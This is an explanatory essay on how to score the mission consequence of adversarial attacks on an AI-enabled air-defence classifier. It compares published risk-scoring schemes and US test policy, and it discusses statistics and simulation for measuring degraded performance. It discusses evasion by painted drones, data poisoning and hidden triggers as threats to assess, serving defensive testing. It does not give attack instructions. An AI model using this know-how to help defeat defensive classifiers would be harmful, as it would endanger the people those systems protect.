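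A test by Vatanpour and colleagues gives the defenders of risk matrices some evidence. They applied a matrix to 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian frequencies from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, and Cox had predicted that matrices would perform worst when the two were negatively correlated. But every infection the matrix rated medium had a higher risk than every one it rated low. Errors appeared only when the researchers added four hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the real data. Two of these were rated medium, although their calculated risk was lower than that of a virus rated low. The low category also covered a thousandfold range of risk. The researchers concluded that users shouldn't abandon matrices entirely but should use them to inform decisions rather than determine them.

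That defence is modest because twelve infections are a small sample, none of them fell into the high or very high risk categories, and the researchers chose the severity ratings themselves.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices were not always better than plain text for presenting risks. When the scales had uneven steps, labels that reflected this helped people understand them. The battery's scale also has uneven steps, so its team should print the range beside each score.

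Cox argues that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. Neither Talbot nor Vatanpour and colleagues answer this objection, the one most relevant to a degraded model. Attacks A and B support it, because a team can defend treating them as equal or as opposites, and no fact about the attacks settles which is right. Fixing the rule and the boundaries in advance means that two teams with the same data would reach the same score, but choosing the rule is still a judgement.

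Krisper would go further and replace the matrix with calculated probability distributions. Someone would still have to state how much loss is tolerable at each level of probability, and Krisper concedes that this threshold is arbitrary too. The change would add precision, since a fall of 0.105 would no longer be converted to a 3.

The precision the team needs depends on how the score will be used. Wilkinson and David (2009) argue in *Back to Basics* that matrices are for ranking risks against each other, not for deciding whether any single risk is tolerable. Teams use a table-top exercise for both purposes. The 1-to-5 score is adequate for roughly ordering a long list of attacks for testing. An official who is about to accept the risk of fielding the battery should see the 0.70 and the 0.14.

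## How do published scoring schemes treat attacks on machine learning?

The battery's team built its own scale, although security researchers have published several ways to score attacks, some for machine learning and others for military missions. Many mix the difficulty of an attack with the harm it does, and some assign the same consequence whether a classifier's detection rate falls by one point or thirty.

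### What CVSS counts as harm

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the industry body FIRST maintains, is the usual method for rating flaws in software. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, and a formula converts the answers to a score from 0 to 10. Some questions ask how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. Others ask how much harm this would do to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the analyst answers "none", "low" or "high" for each. Version 3.1 turns those answers into 0, 0.22 and 0.56, then combines them before scaling the result:

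Impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

A partial loss must be rated either low or high. If a flaw harms only integrity and anyone can easily exploit it over a network without logging in, its overall score is 5.3 when the harm is rated low and 7.5 when it is rated high.

These grades suit a database, where an analyst can find out whether an attacker can change records and which ones, but they are a poor fit for a shift in error rate. Integrity in CVSS concerns altered data, so a painted drone does not count as an integrity violation there or under FIPS 199. Availability concerns whether a service responds, so a classifier that quickly returns wrong answers still counts as available.

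A team could stretch the definition of lost integrity to include wrong labels. The "High" grade covers both a total loss and a smaller loss with direct and serious consequences. Where a base is at stake, a fall in detection from 0.90 to 0.85 might be graded "High", and so would a fall to 0.10. An organisation that depends heavily on integrity can raise its weight in the formula, but this doesn't add any grades.

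### Eight experts and a questionnaire

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea of CVSS to attacks on machine learning in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. To weight the many features that might make an attack severe, they used the analytic hierarchy process, in which eight experts compared the features two at a time.

Bitton and colleagues asked experts, for example, whether data resembling the model's training data or control over what its sensors pick up is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much on a nine-level scale. If an expert rates one item three times as hard to obtain as the other, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With more than two items, an expert's answers can contradict each other. For example, someone who rates A twice as hard as B, and B three times as hard as C, should rate A six times as hard as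 C. Bitton and colleagues measured these contradictions and asked experts to revise their answers until few remained. To keep the questionnaire short, they arranged the items in a hierarchy and had experts compare only those on the same level.

The final score has four parts: what access and knowledge the attacker needs, what type of impact the attack has, how complex it is to carry out, and how often it works. The experts gave the most weight to the attacker's access and knowledge, and less to impact and success rate. Attacks that require little access or knowledge therefore ranked highest, such as evasion by someone who can see only the model's decisions. Poisoning attacks scored fairly low despite their impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training data.

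For the battery's team, a severity score like this mostly measures likelihood. A hidden trigger planted by poisoning could let all ten drones through and still rank near the bottom of the list. If the team used the score as its consequence rating and then rated likelihood separately, it would count the difficulty of the attack twice.

The evidence for the weights is that the eight experts agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and Bitton and colleagues treat anything above 0.6 as strong. This is a reasonable check on whether the experts see attacks the same way, but it can't show whether attacks with higher scores do more harm. Bitton and colleagues did not compare the scores with any measured damage.

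### Adding the attacks to an attack graph

Bitton and colleagues also separate impact from likelihood in one place, their attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder could take through a network and the conditions each step requires. Security teams already used the open-source tool MulVAL to draw such graphs for ordinary flaws, and Bitton and colleagues extend it to cover components such as training data and models. The risk of an attacker's goal is the goal's impact multiplied by the chance of completing the steps before it.

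Their demonstration has an invented company network with two routes to fooling a model:

- The attacker sends queries to the public prediction service and crafts an input that the model gets wrong. The attack has a 0.6 chance of working and an impact of 0.33, so the risk is 0.2.
- The attacker breaks into the web server (0.71), then the database that feeds the model's training (0.61), and then poisons the data (0.35). The impact is 0.66, so the risk is 0.1.

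Under the scheme, the company would deal with the direct route before the poisoning route, although poisoning does more harm. Fixing the web server would also interrupt the poisoning route, but scoring each flaw separately wouldn't reveal that.

The order depends on the chance of success for a low-performance attack, which the paper gives as 0.35 in its worked example and 0.71 in its printed equation. The equation assigns 0.35 to high performance instead. With the equation's values, the poisoning and direct routes would have almost the same risk, at 0.203 and 0.201. The worked example makes more sense, since an attack that performs better should be likelier to succeed, but a team that used the printed equation would get different priorities.

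The impact values are also crude. Tampering scores 0.33 regardless of its extent, and tampering together with denial of service scores 0.66. The scheme seems to give equal weight to tampering, denial of service and disclosure of information, even though the experts had ranked denial of service below the other two. An attack that degrades a classifier scores 0.33 until someone judges that the classifier makes too many wrong predictions to be usable. The scheme then counts the attack as denial of service too, and the score rises to 0.66.

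### FRAME borrows success rates from published papers

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, set out to produce a score that system owners could use without knowing anything about attacks on machine learning. Shabtai had also worked on the 2021 scheme. The owner picks one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire about the system, which a language model has reworded to fit it. Software then scores a long list of possible attacks from 0 to 10 and ranks them:

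Score = 10 × likelihood × impact

Likelihood combines an attack's feasibility with how often similar attacks have worked in academic experiments. Feasibility comes from the owner's answers about what the attacker can reach, such as whether outsiders can alter the training data. Shapira and colleagues had a language model extract the success rates from published papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Where no experiment closely matches the system, the software uses less similar ones and gives them less weight.

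The software calculates likelihood separately for digital and physical attacks, then combines the two. If an attack has a 0.5 chance of working digitally and a 0.2 chance of working physically, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6. The distinction matters for the battery because digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field that Shapira and colleagues examined. A success rate measured on altered image files would probably overstate how often painted attacks work.

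Impact depends entirely on the owner's ratings of each kind of harm, from 0 to 1. For example, the owner rates how severe it would be if an attack made the model give wrong outputs for specific inputs. If an attack causes several kinds of harm, the scheme combines their ratings. The printed formula multiplies together one minus each rating, which would make the impact fall as the harm got worse. The text describes impact rising with harm, so the intended formula is presumably one minus that product, as in CVSS.

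In FRAME, the size of a performance loss can affect the score only through the success rate, which is part of likelihood. If paint hides a third of the drones that the classifier used to recognise, the attack's success rate is one third. The owner's impact rating covers wrong outputs in general and is the same whether an attack causes one or hundreds, so the owner in effect has to guess the consequence.

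The software rescales feasibility so that the easiest attack on each system gets the maximum value, however hard that attack is. This could mislead a team with several systems to protect. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the owner of several models could merge the models' rankings into one list, but the easiest attack on a well-guarded model would then have the same feasibility score as the easiest attack on an exposed one.

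The other problem arises when an owner adds a defence. Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by the attack's success rate against the defended model, but the old score already includes the success rate against the undefended model. If an attack worked 60% of the time before the defence and 30% afterwards, its risk should halve, but this method cuts it by 70%.

In one published example, a model ranks customer reviews for an online shop. The top attack's score falls from 5.98 to 1.80, which moves the attack to fourth place. If the attack had originally worked 60% of the time, its correct score would have been 2.99 and it would still have ranked first.

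### What the nine out of ten measured

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems that organisations were using: the review-ranking model, a malware detector for email, a program that steers traffic in a mobile phone network, an image-quality ranker, a controller for a satellite's radio beams, and a classifier of product relevance. The developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that the most serious attacks on FRAME's list were the biggest risks.

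Three specialists in machine-learning attacks also read a description of each system along with FRAME's output and discussed them as a group. On average, they rated the framework 9 out of 10 for accuracy, and the scores of individual attacks 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

"Accuracy" here means that specialists found FRAME's ranking convincing after reading it. People who see an answer before judging it tend to stay close to it, so a stricter test would have had the specialists rank the attacks first. The evaluation also doesn't compare the scores with the results of real attacks on the six systems. The ratings are still decent evidence that FRAME doesn't produce absurd lists, which is useful for someone choosing what to test.

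They are much weaker evidence about consequence, because none of the six systems is a weapon and only the phone network and the satellite resemble a military system. One concern of the review-ranking model's owners does apply to military systems. They worried more about attacks that make the model rank reviews wrongly than about attacks that slow it down, because users or administrators would soon notice a delay. A battery crew likewise has trouble noticing wrong labels on a display when they look plausible.

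### Running the mission twice

Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues (2022) start instead from the mission in *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis*, a prototype method from the RAND research organisation for US Air Force weapon systems. They call the effect on operational missions the most important consideration in deciding whether to accept a cyber risk. They also consider it impractical to assess every system and mission comprehensively, so anyone who scores this way has to choose where to focus.

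An older scoring method comes from *Evaluating the Impact of Cyber Attacks on Missions*, by Musman, Temin and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The analyst models a mission as a workflow, including the time each activity takes and the computers and information it needs. A simulation of the workflow produces a measure of effectiveness, such as the number of targets destroyed. The analyst then changes the model to reflect a cyber attack and runs it again. The impact is the difference between the two results.

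In their example, a cell is planning a strike on a target that will soon move. At 11:30, an attack on network routers cuts off its information about which aircraft are available, though it still knows about weapons on the ground. Waiting for the network gives the cell more weapons to choose from but less time to strike. In the simulation, the cell can wait ten minutes and lose nothing compared with going ahead at once. If the network is likely to be back within 20 minutes, waiting gives a better chance of success than using ground weapons alone.

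This method allows for partial loss. Musman and colleagues list results it should be able to report, such as a system at 70% of its capacity or a force that can hit only half of its high-value targets. They also object to permanently labeling a system mission-critical, because its importance changes with the phase of the mission, as it would for a classifier that matters for ten minutes a month.

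The method is less helpful for determining where the changed inputs come from. Musman and colleagues sort every cyber attack into six kinds of effect, including interruption, modification and fabrication. Wrong labels from a painted drone come closest to modification. For corrupted information, they propose adding mathematical functions that would lower the measure of effectiveness, but they don't supply any. An analyst of the battery would have to use the calculations about looks, interceptors and raid size instead.

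They also made the changes to the model by hand, and describe the work as research in progress. They demonstrated the method on an example and did not check the predicted impacts against an exercise or a real incident. The method relies on the judgement of whoever builds the mission model, and a wrong assumption in that model would affect both runs.

### A Canadian method for losses after a breach

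*An Approach to Estimate the Impact to Mission Functions Following a Cyber Breach* (Dondo, 2024), from the government agency Defence Research and Development Canada, scores impact on the five functions that the Canadian forces use to organise operations: command, sense, act, shield and sustain. The inputs are seven kinds of loss, each rated from 0 to 10: recovery costs, direct business losses, stolen information, reputation, lost opportunities, harm to people's wellbeing, and collateral damage. For instance, if a breach leaves 40 of a warship's 100 deck crew unable to work, the analyst might enter a 4.

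Dondo turns these ratings into impacts with fuzzy logic, which reasons with overlapping categories. A loss of 7.5 is partly medium (to a degree of 0.17) and partly high (0.5), so a small change in a rating doesn't move it abruptly from one category to the next. Rules such as "if all seven losses are low, the impact on command is low" then connect the losses to the impact. Three levels for each of seven losses make 2,187 possible rules. Dondo and two other experts supplied the judgement, helped by a program that sorted the rules into four groups by their distance from the least damaging case. The result for each function is a number between 0 and 1.

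The overlapping categories would help with a score that sits on a boundary, like the battery's fall of 0.105. But none of the seven losses is a loss of accuracy. The nearest is lost opportunity, meaning what an organisation could have achieved without the breach. If the battery's team entered its lost third of detections as lost opportunity, the rating would be about 3.3. In one of Dondo's tests, lost opportunity was rated 4.8, with smaller losses of recovery time and information, and the impact on the sense function was 0.10, the same as for a breach with no losses.

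Dondo had no data from real breaches that covered the whole model, so the tests used simulated losses and checked only whether the results were consistent with the rules and with one another. The results were mostly consistent. Dondo reports a few cases in which impact fell as damage rose, attributes them to the coarse grouping of the rules, and considers them minor.

One case in the tables looks worse. With five of the losses at 5 and the other two at zero, the impact on command is 0.10. Setting the business and reputational losses to zero as well raises it to 0.45, so a commander would read the less damaging breach as medium impact and the more damaging one as low.

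### A mission that passes or fails on accuracy

Academic researchers have begun to write mission impact methods specifically for AI systems. *iMIA*, a 2026 journal article by Yoon, Thukkaraju and colleagues, models a mission in which roadside computers learn to recognise traffic signs from pictures that passing vehicles send. The attacker can use eight kinds of attack, including corrupted training labels. The mission succeeds if the final model's accuracy reaches a set threshold and the computers deliver their services on time often enough. Otherwise it fails.

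That definition is fair for this mission, whose purpose is an accurate map of signs. It would work badly for the battery, because a classifier just above the accuracy threshold would count as a success however the raid turned out. The battery's own threshold applies to the drones that get through.

The likelihood estimate also has a weakness. For each computer, Yoon and colleagues average three vulnerability ratings out of 10, for software, encryption and unknown flaws, and divide the average by 10 to get the chance that an attacker succeeds. An attacker would have a 40% chance of breaking into a machine rated 9 for software, 1 for encryption and 2 for unknown flaws. Because an attacker needs only one way in, the 9 should count for more than the other two ratings.

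The method does handle limited evidence well. It uses subjective logic, which divides an estimate into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, with the uncertainty shrinking as observations increase. Yoon and colleagues apply this to an opponent's past choices, but a test team could apply it to trial raids. Three wins in four raids would give a belief of 0.50, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.33. With 75 wins in 100, the win rate would be the same but the uncertainty would be only 0.02.

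As evidence for the method, Yoon and colleagues report that it improved the traffic-sign system by 11% to 20% on four measures, including 14% for prediction accuracy. These figures measure how well the system withstood attack and don't establish that the method grades an attack's severity correctly.

### The same attack under three schemes

Suppose paint cuts the battery's detection probability from 0.90 to 0.60. The 2021 scheme classes this as tampering, with an impact of 0.33. For FRAME, assume that the attack has the highest feasibility and works only as a physical attack, that the owner rates the harm from wrong labels at 0.9, and that published experiments give the correct success rate. The paint prevents one in three of the detections the battery would otherwise make (0.30 out of 0.90), so the score is 10 × 1/3 × 0.9, or 3.0. The MITRE method calculates how much the paint lowers the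 battery's chance of winning the raid.

The table adds a milder attack that cuts detection to 0.80, and shows the 0.60 case for both independent looks and looks that always agree.

| Scheme | Cut to 0.60, looks always agree | Cut to 0.60, looks independent | Cut to 0.80, looks always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitton and colleagues, impact (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shapira and colleagues, risk score (0 to 10) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
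| Musman and colleagues, fall in chance of success | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The scores are on different scales, but their order can be compared. The 2021 scheme can't separate the three cases because it records the kind of harm an attack does but not the amount. FRAME separates the attacks by how much detection is lost, so it scores the cut in detection to 0.60 three times as high as the cut to 0.80. It has no input for whether repeated looks agree. The mission calculation ranks the cut to 0.80 with looks that always agree above the cut to 0.60 with independent looks, which reverses FRAME's order.

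An owner could fix this by running the raid calculation first and entering the fall in the chance of success as FRAME's impact rating. For the worst case in the table, the rating would be 0.56 instead of 0.9. The owner would also have to redefine the success rate as the chance that the paint lowers detection to 0.60. The 0.56 already includes the missed drones, so multiplying it by the original success rate of one third would count them twice and give a score of 1.9. If the paint were certain to lower detection to 0.60, the score would be 5.6.

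## Can tests and simulations supply the numbers a score needs?

The battery's score of 4 rests on invented assumptions that detection probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, that an interceptor hits four times in five, and that repeated looks at the same drone always give the same result. A real team would have to measure these, and US policy already requires many of the tests that could do it. But there are usually too few live trials to determine the score category, and a simulation that accurately predicts the battery's normal performance can be badly wrong about its performance after an attack on its AI.

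### What US policy requires testers to measure

The DoD manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, in force since December 2024, requires a mission-based risk assessment to shape the test strategy. The assessment should quantify risks "where possible". Tests of the model alone may track its performance under attack, and live-fire tests must include evasion, data poisoning and attempts to extract information from the model. Testers must also combine the live system with simulation, partly to study safely how it performs when degraded. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it has no rule for converting a metric such as recall into a consequence.

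The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a companion manual, comes closer to the quantity the battery's team needs. It requires testers to find the limits of the environment within which a system can operate "at a stated likelihood of success" for its users' missions. The battery's 0.70 and 0.14 are likelihoods of this kind. The manual also requires validating the risk assessment with live data and simulation results, so a table-top score of 4 is a prediction for the tests to check.

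The Department of War lists "quantitative analysis of system performance degradations" among the uses of cyber test data in its 2026 manual. Several of the manual's other rules affect a consequence score:

- Testers can't leave out a component because they know it will fail.
- They must assess what happens when an attacker exploits several weaknesses at once.
- The test plan has to describe how the team will determine the severity of each vulnerability, so the team chooses the method.
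- The report must give the "measured, observed, anticipated, or estimated" effects on the mission.

A measured effect is much stronger evidence than an anticipated one. Both can appear in the same part of the report, so a team should label each number as measured or anticipated.

The manual's examples of attacks on AI include poisoning training data and model parameters, altering analytics, and copying a model. A painted drone fits only under "other attacks". Testers are free to include paint, but a team that worked through the named examples could miss it.

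Reports must also describe any use of white cards, which let a referee declare that a step in an attack has succeeded although nobody carried it out. White cards suit a consequence score. A referee could give the crew a classifier altered to miss four drones in ten and see how the raid turns out. The trial would not show whether an enemy could cause those misses, which is a question for the likelihood score. But the altered classifier has to copy the pattern of the real attack. Paint would hide the same drones on every look, so if the classifier missed drones at random instead, the crew would face a much easier problem.

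### From a metric to a mission effect

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells testers to map a model's performance metrics to mission metrics. For classifiers, it notes that testers will typically measure only counts of right and wrong labels, and that the evaluation must tie these counts to mission effectiveness. The result depends on "the specifics of what the model got right and what it got wrong". The passage then explains accuracy, precision and recall, but gives no formula for tying the counts to mission effectiveness.

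The guidebook gives a hypothetical example of a developer maximising the wrong measure. A detector samples the air for chemical weapons, and the contract rewards the developer for a high probability of detecting an attack. Training then heavily penalises missed attacks, which tends to raise the false alarm rate, possibly until troops can't use the detector on real missions, even though its detection probability would still look excellent. The guidebook advises testers to find out which measure the developers are trying to maximise and to warn the program manager if it doesn't match the mission.

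The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act physically without continuous human control. It lists quantified risks among its methods of analysis, but reports that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. Without a written mission threshold, a team can't calculate the chance of missing it. The autonomy guidebook refers readers to Version 3.0 of the department's cyber testing guidebook, which came out later, in June 2025, for cyber risks specific to AI.

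### Does damage to the model predict damage to the system?

Testing the model alone is the cheapest way to get a number, but that number may not predict the effect on the mission. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, the relationship between a model's robustness and a system's may be complex. A model's worst errors may occur in conditions so rare in operations that the risk is tolerable, or they may occur at moments critical to the mission. Other components and the system's users can also interact with the model in ways that testing it alone wouldn't reveal.

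The driving studies described earlier support this. A ranking by average detection would have misled the tester in both the 2023 stop-sign experiments by Wang and colleagues and the simulations of a car following another vehicle.

The percentages from these studies shouldn't be applied to weapons. A stop sign stays still, and the car's speed and brakes determine the distance at which it must detect the sign, whereas an enemy can choose a drone's path, speed and time of arrival. A car can usually slow down when a classification is uncertain, but an air-defense battery has no harmless option, since holding fire may let a drone in and firing may kill a friendly pilot. The reason the averages failed probably does apply to a battery, because it also has a tracker, a deadline and a physical response between the classifier's errors and the outcome.

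RAND researchers concluded in a 2022 study of the operational feasibility of adversarial attacks that those designed to hide objects pose less risk to defence systems than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target and are hard to deploy, and an enemy often has cheaper ways to hide. These findings mostly concern the likelihood of an attack, so they are no reason to lower its consequence score.

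In some programs, testers can only test the whole system because the government has no right to query the model separately. The AI guidebook advises them to look in the system's behaviour for failures typical of machine learning, such as poor worst-case performance and sharp reactions to small changes. They couldn't measure the classifier's 0.90 directly, but they could still count the drones that get through.

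Testers can also go wrong by measuring the parts separately and multiplying the results. The Department of War allows test teams to split a test into separate events and fill gaps with simulation when testing a whole attack sequence would be too risky. The combined data should then be as useful as data from one event. For the battery, one team might measure recognition under attack at 0.60, and another might measure interceptor hits on ordinary targets at 0.80. The product is 0.48, which gives the battery a 0.14 chance of winning.

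The 0.80 hit rate may change under attack, however. If the classifier takes longer to recognise each drone, crews will fire later, and the hit rate might fall to 0.60. The battery would then stop each drone with probability 0.36 and win 3% of raids. If the classifier still recognises the large, slow drones but misses the rest, the hit rate might rise to 0.90, and the battery would win 25% of raids. The chance of success would fall by 0.67 in the first case, which scores 5, and by 0.46 in the second, which scores 4. Testers can find the actual rate by measuring hits on the drones that the attacked classifier recognises.

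### Forty wins in fifty raids

Even a perfectly realistic test gives an uncertain answer if it is small. A battery that wins 40 of 50 trial raids has an observed success rate of 0.80, but a somewhat better or worse battery could easily have produced the same result. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 experiments. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

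(p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.80 and n = 50, the interval is centered at 0.78 with a margin of 0.11, so it runs from about 0.67 to 0.89.

If these 50 raids took place under attack, and the battery is known to win 95% of raids when healthy, the best estimate of the fall in its probability of winning a raid is 0.15, which scores 3 on the battery team's scale. But the fall could be as small as 0.06, which scores 2, or as large as 0.28, which also scores 3.

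The uncertainty grows when the team also has to estimate the healthy rate from trials. The table uses the original battery, which wins 70% of its raids when healthy and 14% under attack, and assumes that the trial results match those rates exactly. The interval for the fall in win rate combines the Wilson intervals for the two conditions.

| Raids in each condition | Target drones needed in all | 95% interval for the fall | Possible scores |
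|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.38 to 0.69 | 4 or 5 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 0.47 to 0.63 | 4 or 5 |
| 800 | 16,000 | 0.52 to just under 0.60 | 4 |

The last step takes so many raids because the true fall of 0.56 is close to the boundary at 0.60. Few test programs could afford 16,000 target drones to choose between a 4 and a 5. A program that can afford only 50 raids should report the score as "4 or 5".

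### Counting drones instead of raids

Testers need fewer raids for the same precision if they count individual drones rather than wins. Each raid gives one win or loss but ten drone results, so 50 raids under attack give 500. If the classifier recognises 300 of the 500 drones, the 95% interval for its detection probability is 0.56 to 0.64. Using both ends of that interval in the raid calculation gives a chance of winning between 0.10 and 0.20. Counting the raids themselves, with seven wins in 50, gives a wider interval of 0.07 to 0.26.

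The narrower range depends on the assumption that one drone's fate doesn't affect what testers should expect for the others. If all ten drones in a raid share the same light and the same paint, the classifier may recognise most of them or hardly any, and 500 drones then contain much less information than 500 separate tests. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

Effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

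Here m is the group size, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two members of the same group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With ten drones per raid and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 drones give about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the interval for the detection probability widens to between 0.50 and 0.69.

The correction can be drastic for video. A test that films one painted drone for 600 frames appears to have 600 trials, but if the correlation between frames is 0.9, the effective number is 1.1. The film could not justify reporting the classifier's detection probability under attack to three decimal places, because it shows only one drone.

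Correlation within a raid also changes the chance of winning, as in the earlier example where the classifier recognised either a whole raid or none of it. The team can estimate the detection probability by counting drones, but before relying on the calculation it has to compare the calculated spread of results between raids with the observed spread.

### Average attacks and worst attacks

The trials so far all used one attack, but an enemy can choose among many. The Department of Defense recommends measuring the average and the worst case by different methods. Designed experiments, which spread a limited number of tests evenly over the conditions of interest, can measure the average. To find the worst case, testers need to search, using each result to choose the next test.

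Designed experiments rely on estimating performance between the tested points. This works for an aircraft because its performance generally changes smoothly and engineers know where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. For most machine-learning models, no comparable theory predicts where performance will suddenly change. If testers viewed a drone painted to evade detection from 30 and 60 degrees, they might measure a detection probability of 0.90 at each angle. Interpolating between these results would give 0.90 at 45 degrees, even if the paint completely hid the drone between 40 and 50 degrees and an enemy who knew this would approach at 45.

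Searching for the worst attack creates a different statistical problem, because the attack that does best in testing may be partly lucky. Suppose testers try 20 paint patterns, fly 50 drones with each, and report the pattern with the lowest detection probability. If all 20 patterns really lower detection to 0.60, the reported pattern will show about 0.47 on average, by chance alone. With looks that always agree, the team would then calculate a fall of 0.66 and score the attack 5, when the true fall is 0.56 and the correct score is 4. Testers can correct this by flying the winning pattern another 50 times and using only the new results for the score.

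A retest will not reproduce the original conditions exactly. Tiny differences in input can sharply change some models' output, and testers may be unable to recreate the same input twice. Two sound tests can therefore give different results, so a single successful or failed demonstration is poor evidence of how often an attack works.

Mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling. Formal methods can bound a trained model's error over a range of inputs, which would give testers a true worst case for that range. The AI guidebook cites a tool that proved safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, but says that applying formal methods to machine learning is still largely a research area. Also, a proof that covers small changes to an image would not cover a newly painted drone, because the paint may change every pixel of the drone.

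### What simulation adds

Simulation can remove most of the sampling error. With 10,000 simulated raids, the battery's team could estimate a 0.14 chance of winning to within about 0.007. The team could also vary the raid size, weather and paint, and study attacks too dangerous to stage over a real base.

The result depends on what the simulation contains. A simple raid model has no classifier, so the analyst enters a detection probability of 0.60 and the computer draws random numbers to decide which drones the battery misses. Such a model can turn known inputs into a chance of success, but it can't show that the paint lowers detection to 0.60 or that separate looks at a drone agree. Running it a million times makes the estimate more precise but doesn't test the assumptions.

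A more detailed simulation feeds artificial sensor data to the battery's real software. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, the most faithful version runs that software in real time, and any version that doesn't use the actual software on its intended processors may miss important failures. The government can run these simulations only if it has bought the rights to the software and keeps people who can operate it, so a program that settles its contracts without involving testers may be unable to use them.

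Artificial images can also mislead because models can depend on features that people ignore. A simulated drone that looks convincing to an engineer may lack a texture or a pattern of sensor noise that the classifier uses. The classifier might then miss simulated drones that it would recognise in the field, or paint that defeats it on a screen might fail outdoors. A simulator that worked well for conventional software therefore needs more testing before anyone uses it to supply inputs to a machine-learning model.

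Timing can also cause errors. If the simulator delivers radar and camera readings at the same instant but the real camera lags by half a second, the software will join readings into tracks more easily in the simulation than in a raid.

### Validating the attacked condition

The Department of Defense requires developers to verify that a simulation works as designed and validate that it represents reality well enough for its purpose. An official then accredits it for a specific use. The department's survivability manual requires all three steps before simulation can replace live tests. Because accreditation covers a specific use, a simulation accredited to predict the healthy battery's performance shouldn't be treated as accredited to predict the battery's performance under attack.

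The battery's simulation assumes that looks at the same drone are independent, which is true when nobody is attacking the classifier. Live raids confirm the predicted success rate of 0.88. Testers then measure the classifier under attack, find an average detection probability of 0.60 per look, and enter it in the same simulation. But the paint defeats every look at a third of the drones, as in the earlier example.

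| | Simulation | Real raids |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, healthy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance of success, attacked | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Fall | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Score | 3 | 5 |

The simulation was accurate for the healthy battery, and the testers gave it the correct average detection probability under attack. Its results for the attacked battery were wrong because the attack changed how the misses were arranged, which data from the healthy battery could not have revealed.

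A few live trials under attack would probably have exposed the error. If the battery's true chance of winning a raid were the simulated 0.77, it would win three or fewer raids in only about one of every 500 sets of ten. If the true chance were 0.23, it would do so in about four of every five sets. Ten raids are far too few to choose between neighbouring categories, but they can often show that a simulation is badly wrong.

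An even cheaper check is to fly single drones past the sensors without firing any interceptors. With 30 painted drones and three looks at each, the simulation predicts that the classifier will miss about two drones on all three looks, while the real paint would make it miss about ten.

The AI guidebook describes a similar approach, in which developers build a series of increasingly detailed simulations. The detailed versions check the simplifications in the simpler ones, and live tests support the whole series. For the battery, the detailed version would run the real classifier on images of one painted drone along its whole flight path, to find out whether it gives the same answer at each look. The simpler version could then run thousands of raids with the corrected pattern.

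Existing methods can validate a simulation when live tests cover only a small part of its range. But the guidebook warns that they don't work across regions without live data where the system may behave in a highly nonlinear way. An untested attack on a classifier may well be in such a region. In that case, a team should report the simulated fall as an estimate that depends on named assumptions, and leave out the narrow interval that 10,000 runs would produce.

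The battery's team would need several kinds of test to fill in its score:

| Number needed | Practical source | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability per look, healthy and attacked | The real classifier, run on field images | Using images unlike those the sensors will see |
| How often looks agree | Repeated passes by single drones | Counting every frame as a separate trial |
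| Hits on recognised drones | Live firing, or simulated engagements with the attack present | Using the hit rate for drones that nobody disguised |
| How many errors the crew catches, and how soon | Exercises with real crews | Telling the crew that an attack is coming |
| Chance of winning the raid | Simulation, with a few live raids as a check | Validating only the healthy battery |

### Which model the numbers describe

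All of these figures describe one version of the classifier. The DoD manual tells testers to allow for the possibility that training a model several times on the same data will produce different models. An interval from 500 drones accounts for chance variation among trials but not among training runs, so it may not contain the next version's detection probability. Engineers may also compress a model to fit the battery's computer, and the manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression. Test results for the larger laboratory version would not establish how the compressed one behaves.

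The baseline can change even if the software doesn't. An enemy may buy a new type of drone, or the battery may deploy to a place with different birds. If the healthy detection probability fell from 0.90 to 0.80, the healthy battery would win 49% of its raids instead of 70%. An attack that still lowered detection to 0.60 would then reduce the chance of success by 35 percentage points instead of 56. The score would be 4 in both cases, but it would not reflect the commander's worse position, with the battery losing about half its raids even without an attack. The team should therefore remeasure the healthy and attacked conditions together and report both chances of success.

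### What outsiders can see

Most readers will never see these measurements for a real weapon. The Department of War requires cyber test teams to send their data and reports to repositories managed by the program, where authorised users can read them. Reports must also follow the system's classification rules. These restrictions are justified, because an enemy could exploit a report identifying a pattern that makes a particular air-defence system miss a third of its targets.

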